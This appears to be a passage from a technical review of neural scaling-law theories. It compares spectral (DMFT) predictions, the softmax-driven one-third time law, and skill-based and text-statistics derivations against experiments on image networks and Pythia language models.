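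For nonlinear activations, the sampling method described earlier usually has to factorise the noise covariance matrix in every iteration. With P training examples and T steps, this takes on the order of (PT)³ operations, or 10^12 for 100 examples and 100 steps. Ten steps on 1,000 examples take the same number, because only the product PT matters, so a larger data set means a shorter run for the same amount of computation. For 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, a single kernel would fill about 20 petabytes.

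## Tests on trained networks, and rival explanations

Researchers can test the theory on realistic networks without solving the full equations. They measure the spectral exponent b and the source exponent β from a network's kernel at the start of training, put them into the power-law formulas, and compare the predicted loss with the network's loss curves.

### Image classifiers

In their 2024 paper, Bordelon and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, residual networks whose width is easy to vary, to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a greatly enlarged version of a standard image data set. The eigenvalues of the initial kernel fell as k^(−2.0), and the part of the target beyond mode k fell as k^(−0.15), which gives b = 2.0 and β = 0.075. This task is very hard, since a student that learns ten times as many modes still has 71% of its previous error.

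The random-feature formula, bβ/(1 + b), predicts that the loss falls with computation as F^(−0.05). Linearised versions of the networks followed this prediction closely. But at that rate a thousandfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only 29%, so similar exponents are hard to tell apart. The values of b and β that Lavie and colleagues measured on a similar task would give an exponent of 0.06 in place of 0.05.

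Ordinary versions of the same networks, which learn features, had a clearly steeper slope, and their kernels kept changing throughout 64 passes over the data. For b = 2.0 and bβ = 0.15, the feature-learning formula, 2bβ/(2 + b(1 + β)), gives an exponent of about 0.07. This value is calculated from the formula, not fitted to the measured curves. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation at an exponent of 0.05, but about 15,000 times at 0.072.

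### Functions on a circle

A cleaner test needs a task whose difficulty the experimenter can set. In their paper on feature learning, Bordelon and colleagues trained networks of depth 4 and width 512 on functions of an angle θ:

y(θ) = Σ_k k^(−q) cos(kθ).

The activation was max(0,h)^p. For these inputs the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel are sines and cosines, and its eigenvalues fall as k^(−2p). Therefore

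b = 2p, β = (2q − 1)/(2p).

A rougher target (smaller q) or a smoother activation (larger p) makes the task harder. With q = 1 and p = 1, for example, β is 0.5 and the predicted time exponent is 0.67, compared with 0.5 in the lazy regime. Squaring the activation while keeping the same target halves β to 0.25 and lowers the predicted exponent to 0.40.

Each training step used new examples. The measured curves agreed well with the predicted exponent, β for easy tasks and 2β/(1 + β) for hard ones, whether the experimenters changed the target or the activation. This is the best evidence that the theory applies to nonlinear networks, because it tests how the exponent varies with β rather than a single value.

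The agreement is also slightly puzzling, because the formula comes from a model with two trained layers. For a four-layer linear network, the theorem of Watanabe and colleagues gives an exponent of 4β/(1 + 3β), which is 0.80 at β = 0.5. Perhaps the depth-dependent law sets in too late to be visible, as it can in linear networks with small initial weights.

### Where the image tests fail

The same paper returned to images, using datasets large enough to follow training over several orders of magnitude in time. One was MNIST-1M, a set of handwritten digits made for the paper with a diffusion model. The new time exponent described training on this set very well.

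On CIFAR-5M, residual networks with strong feature learning followed the predicted power law at first, but their loss then began to fall faster than the theory allows. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that the learned features may leave the span of the initial ones, which cannot happen in the model, or may change according to a different rule from the model's.

Depth is another possible explanation. For β = 0.075, the linear theory gives a time exponent of 0.14 with two layers and 0.24 with four. But depth made no such difference on the circle, so this explanation works only if depth matters more for image networks. Whatever the explanation, the initial kernel does not determine the whole loss curve on CIFAR-5M, a fairly simple task compared with those that large models learn.

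### A one-third law from the softmax

Softmax converts a language model's outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that softmax and cross-entropy together can produce a power law even if the data contain none.

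A short argument gives the exponent. Suppose the correct class is always the one with the largest teacher output. A softmax can express complete certainty only with infinite logits, so the student's weights keep growing. Let M be their overlap with the teacher's weights. When M is large, the student is almost certain about every input except those where the two leading classes are within about 1/M of a tie. Such inputs make up a fraction of about 1/M of the data, and each adds a loss of order one. So L ~ 1/M, and gradient flow gives

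dM/dt ~ −dL/dM ~ 1/M², M ~ t^(1/3), L ~ t^(−1/3).

The data enter only through the density of near-ties, which affects the constant but not the exponent, provided the density is not zero. Reducing the loss tenfold requires training a thousand times as long.

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, derived the law from mean-field equations of the Saad–Solla type, for a one-layer student that sees fresh Gaussian inputs. They follow M and the variance v of the student's weights in directions perpendicular to the teacher's. At late times,

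dM/dt = (aη/M²)(π²/6 + v),

dv/dt = (2a/M) [(η²/B) G(v) − 2ηv],

where a depends on the number of classes, B is the batch size, and G(v) is a known function that starts at 0.39. Batch noise keeps v above zero. The share of wrong answers is proportional to √v/M, so it also falls as t^(−1/3). Without batch noise it would fall faster than any power, while the law for the loss would stay the same.

If the learning rate η falls as t^(−1/2), where t counts steps, the exponent for wrong answers rises to 0.42, but the exponent for the loss drops to 0.17. The loss law holds in terms of accumulated learning rate, τ = ∫η dt, not the number of steps.

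In simulations by Kühn and colleagues, giving the inputs a power-law spectrum lengthened the early part of training, but the late decay remained consistent with an exponent of one third. With real image labels, the error levelled off before this power law could become visible.

### The evidence from language models

The derivation by Liu and colleagues requires the logits to be large but still far below their final size. For Gaussian logits, this means a standard deviation above about √(2 ln n), where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They put this threshold at 4.55 and estimated that logits need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to match the average uncertainty of language. If the standard deviation grows as t^(1/3), it rises from 4.55 to 6.87 while t increases by a factor of only 3.4, so a long power law would require many predictions to be much sharper than the average.

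Liu and colleagues tested the law on Pythia, a suite of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. After they subtracted a fitted constant, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3. The output logits grew at about the expected rate at first, then stopped growing, although the loss continued to follow the same power law. They attribute the later decrease in loss to changes in the direction of the weights, which their solution does not cover.

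A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, instead places the bottleneck in attention, which also uses a softmax, to decide how much weight each earlier token receives. In Pythia-12B, the logits of some attention heads were still growing with an exponent near 1/3 late in training. The mechanism is the same, because a head that must select one token sharply also needs ever larger logits. But the two papers attribute the same exponent in the same models to different components, so the exponent alone cannot identify the cause.

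### Neural scaling universality

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build a general account on this law. They propose that the loss of a language model with width m and ℓ layers is

L = c_τ τ^(−1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0.

The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The depth term comes from many similar layers averaging out one another's errors. The data and architecture change the constants but not the exponents.

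A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, m and ℓ grow in proportion, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If the number of training tokens is proportional to τ, the loss also falls as the number of tokens to the power −1/3. The compute-optimal rule then gives N ~ F^(1/2), which agrees with the result from Hoffmann's group. It also gives L − L_0 ~ F^(−1/6), so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the computation.

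The fits to Pythia cover eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When the exponent was left free, the fits to four of these models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. Hoffmann's group reported a data exponent of 0.28 for the runs behind Chinchilla, and a later replication found 0.37. Liu and Gore also obtained good fits to Farseer, a separately designed model family.

The Pythia fits exclude the first one or two of 13 checkpoints, and those for width and depth also exclude the two smallest models. The Chinchilla fits exclude runs with too few training tokens, which clearly do not follow the formula. These exclusions are reasonable for a law meant to hold only for large, well-trained models, but they also remove the runs most likely to show a different exponent. Fitting the constant L_0 also makes it somewhat easier for the formula to match the remaining curves.

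### Fixed or task-dependent exponents

In the spectral theory, the time exponent depends on β and so should differ between tasks, whereas in the universality account, changing the data changes only the constants.

One reply is that the theories concern different losses. The DMFT results above assume square loss and an output that is linear in the readout weights, so no quantity has to grow without limit. This reply defends the tests on circle functions but does not extend easily to Transformers. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, a small Pythia model learned to reproduce the logits of a trained one under square loss. The output logits soon stopped growing, as they should without a softmax at the output, but some attention logits continued to grow, and the loss late in training still had a power-law tail with an exponent near 1/3.

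Kühn and colleagues also found the one-third law for wrong answers in a two-class model with square loss and an output that saturates at ±1. So the important distinction is whether a saturating function somewhere in the network has to learn a sharp decision.

The published exponents also do not rule out the spectral theory. With b = 5/3 and β = 1/5, its feature-learning formulas give the same exponents as the universality account: 1/3 for time and model size, 1/6 for computation, and 1/2 for the growth of N with F. This agreement is weak evidence for the spectral theory, since two free parameters can be adjusted to fit many results, but it means that fits to one kind of data cannot decide between the two accounts. A better test would be to measure b and β from the initial kernel of a language model, or to train the same model on data sets with very different spectra.

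Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may describe a different stage of training. Early on, the network's predictions are vague, the softmax is nearly linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions sharpen and the one-third law applies. This order is hard to explain if the two mechanisms simply add, because the power law with the smaller exponent dominates a sum at late times. A term with a data-dependent exponent of 0.15 should therefore outlast one with an exponent of 1/3. The faster process can become visible only after the slower one finishes or reaches a limit set by the model.

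### Discrete skills

Another family of theories divides the task into separate skills instead of spectral modes. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many small units of knowledge or ability, which they call quanta, and that the frequencies of these quanta fall as a power law in their rank (Zipf's law).

Suppose skill k is needed with frequency k^(−ν), where ν is above 1, and the network learns it after a fixed number of encounters. By time t it has learned the first t^(1/ν) skills. The rest account for a loss of

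L ~ t^(−(1−1/ν)).

If each skill also takes up a fixed number of parameters, the size limit is N^(−(ν−1)). These are the formulas for a lazy student with b = ν and β = 1 − 1/ν, so one cannot tell skills from modes using a smooth total loss curve. One has to look at individual skills, which should appear abruptly, or at the relation between the exponents. A time exponent of 1/3 requires ν = 1.5, which gives a size exponent of 1/2, whereas the fits to language models give roughly equal exponents for data and size.

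Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that later papers proved versions of this idea for associative memories, a set of parity problems, and the two-layer networks of Ren and colleagues described earlier, in which each target neuron acts as one skill.

In Kühn and colleagues' model, which combines skills with the one-third law, the error on each skill falls as t^(−1/3) once the network has begun to learn it. The total error falls with the smaller of the exponents 1/3 and 1 − 1/ν, so when ν is below 1.5, the rare skills make it fall more slowly than t^(−1/3). If a network has room for only the most common skills, its error approaches a floor as t^(−1/3) after it has begun to learn all of them. Kühn and colleagues suggest that this may happen in Pythia, where long training at a fixed size mostly refines patterns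 that the model already represents. A slow, data-dependent stage could then come before a faster one.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues derived an exponent for language models without using a kernel. Their theory concerns the amount of data, with enough parameters and training for neither to limit the loss. It needs two measurements from the text. The first is how much the uncertainty about the next token, H_n, decreases when a reader knows the previous n tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with their distance n. Both follow approximate power laws:

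H_n − H_∞ ~ n^(−g), correlation ~ n^(−c).

In a text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of size P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance n* where (n*)^(−c) is about P^(−1/2), which gives n* ~ P^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, the remaining loss is due to the context it cannot yet use:

L − H_∞ ~ (n*)^(−g) ~ P^(−g/(2c)).

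| Text | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Transformers trained from scratch on different amounts of these texts followed the predicted slopes. In a stricter test, the experimenters measured the loss separately for predictions from each context length n. When they divided P by n^(2c) and multiplied the loss by n^g, the curves for different n approximately coincided, which the one-third law does not predict.

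These exponents are about half those in the universality account. Part of the difference may come from the irreducible loss, which *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* criticises the data analysis for ignoring. If the true law is L_0 + c_P P^(−1/3), the total loss has a log-log slope of magnitude 1/3 times the reducible share of the loss. A slope of 0.185 would correspond to a reducible share of 56%, and Kaplan's 0.095 to 29%. The slope would then become shallower as training data increased, so measurements over a wider range of P could distinguish the two explanations.

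The experiments so far cover only a short range, since even with the largest data sets the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The theory also assumes that models learn quickly within the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. If they are right, lazy training would have a worse exponent than the one the text allows.

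### Transformers and Adam

Existing mean-field theories of complete Transformers mostly concern questions other than timescale separation and scaling laws. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) describes the attention heads by a distribution over their parameters, as in the theory of wide two-layer networks. It changes attention slightly by fixing one weight matrix and adding a bias so that gradient flow is well defined, then gives conditions under which training converges. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) studies large-size limits under a variant of Adam.

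Adam is a weak point for the one-third law too, because the derivation uses gradient flow and Liu and colleagues assume that Adam follows the gradient on average. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) tested this in a small softmax model by splitting the loss into a part due to the size of the weights and a part due to their direction. The two parts fell with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 under SGD, but 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam, so the total loss under Adam did not follow one power law at a fixed learning rate. The paper still concludes that the best scaling with data follows a one-third law for both optimisers. If that is right, the exponent in language models depends on good tuning as well as on the softmax.

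### Where the spectra come from

Even when the DMFT predictions succeed, they start from a measured spectrum. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) describes the same dependence of the loss on the spectrum in a related model. Power laws in the statistics of the data pass through the random features and become power laws in the loss, which levels off when the power law in the data ends. A critic can fairly object that such accounts explain the power law in the loss by assuming another power law that they don't explain.

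The replacement still has some value, because experiments can contradict the exponents predicted from b and β, as the late CIFAR-5M curves did. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues has a similar limitation, since it takes g and c from the text. The softmax theory avoids this problem for the time exponent but needs separate mechanisms for width and depth. Huang and Deng's review describes the mechanism behind empirical scaling laws as still under active investigation.

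The loss can also follow a power law when the data has no obvious one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law scaling for models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. The circle experiments show one way a network can produce part of the spectrum itself. The angles are spread evenly, yet the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(−2) for the activation max(0,h) because of the kink at zero. Here the architecture determines b, and only the roughness of the target has to be chosen. For photographs and text, researchers still have to measure both b and the roughness of the target.
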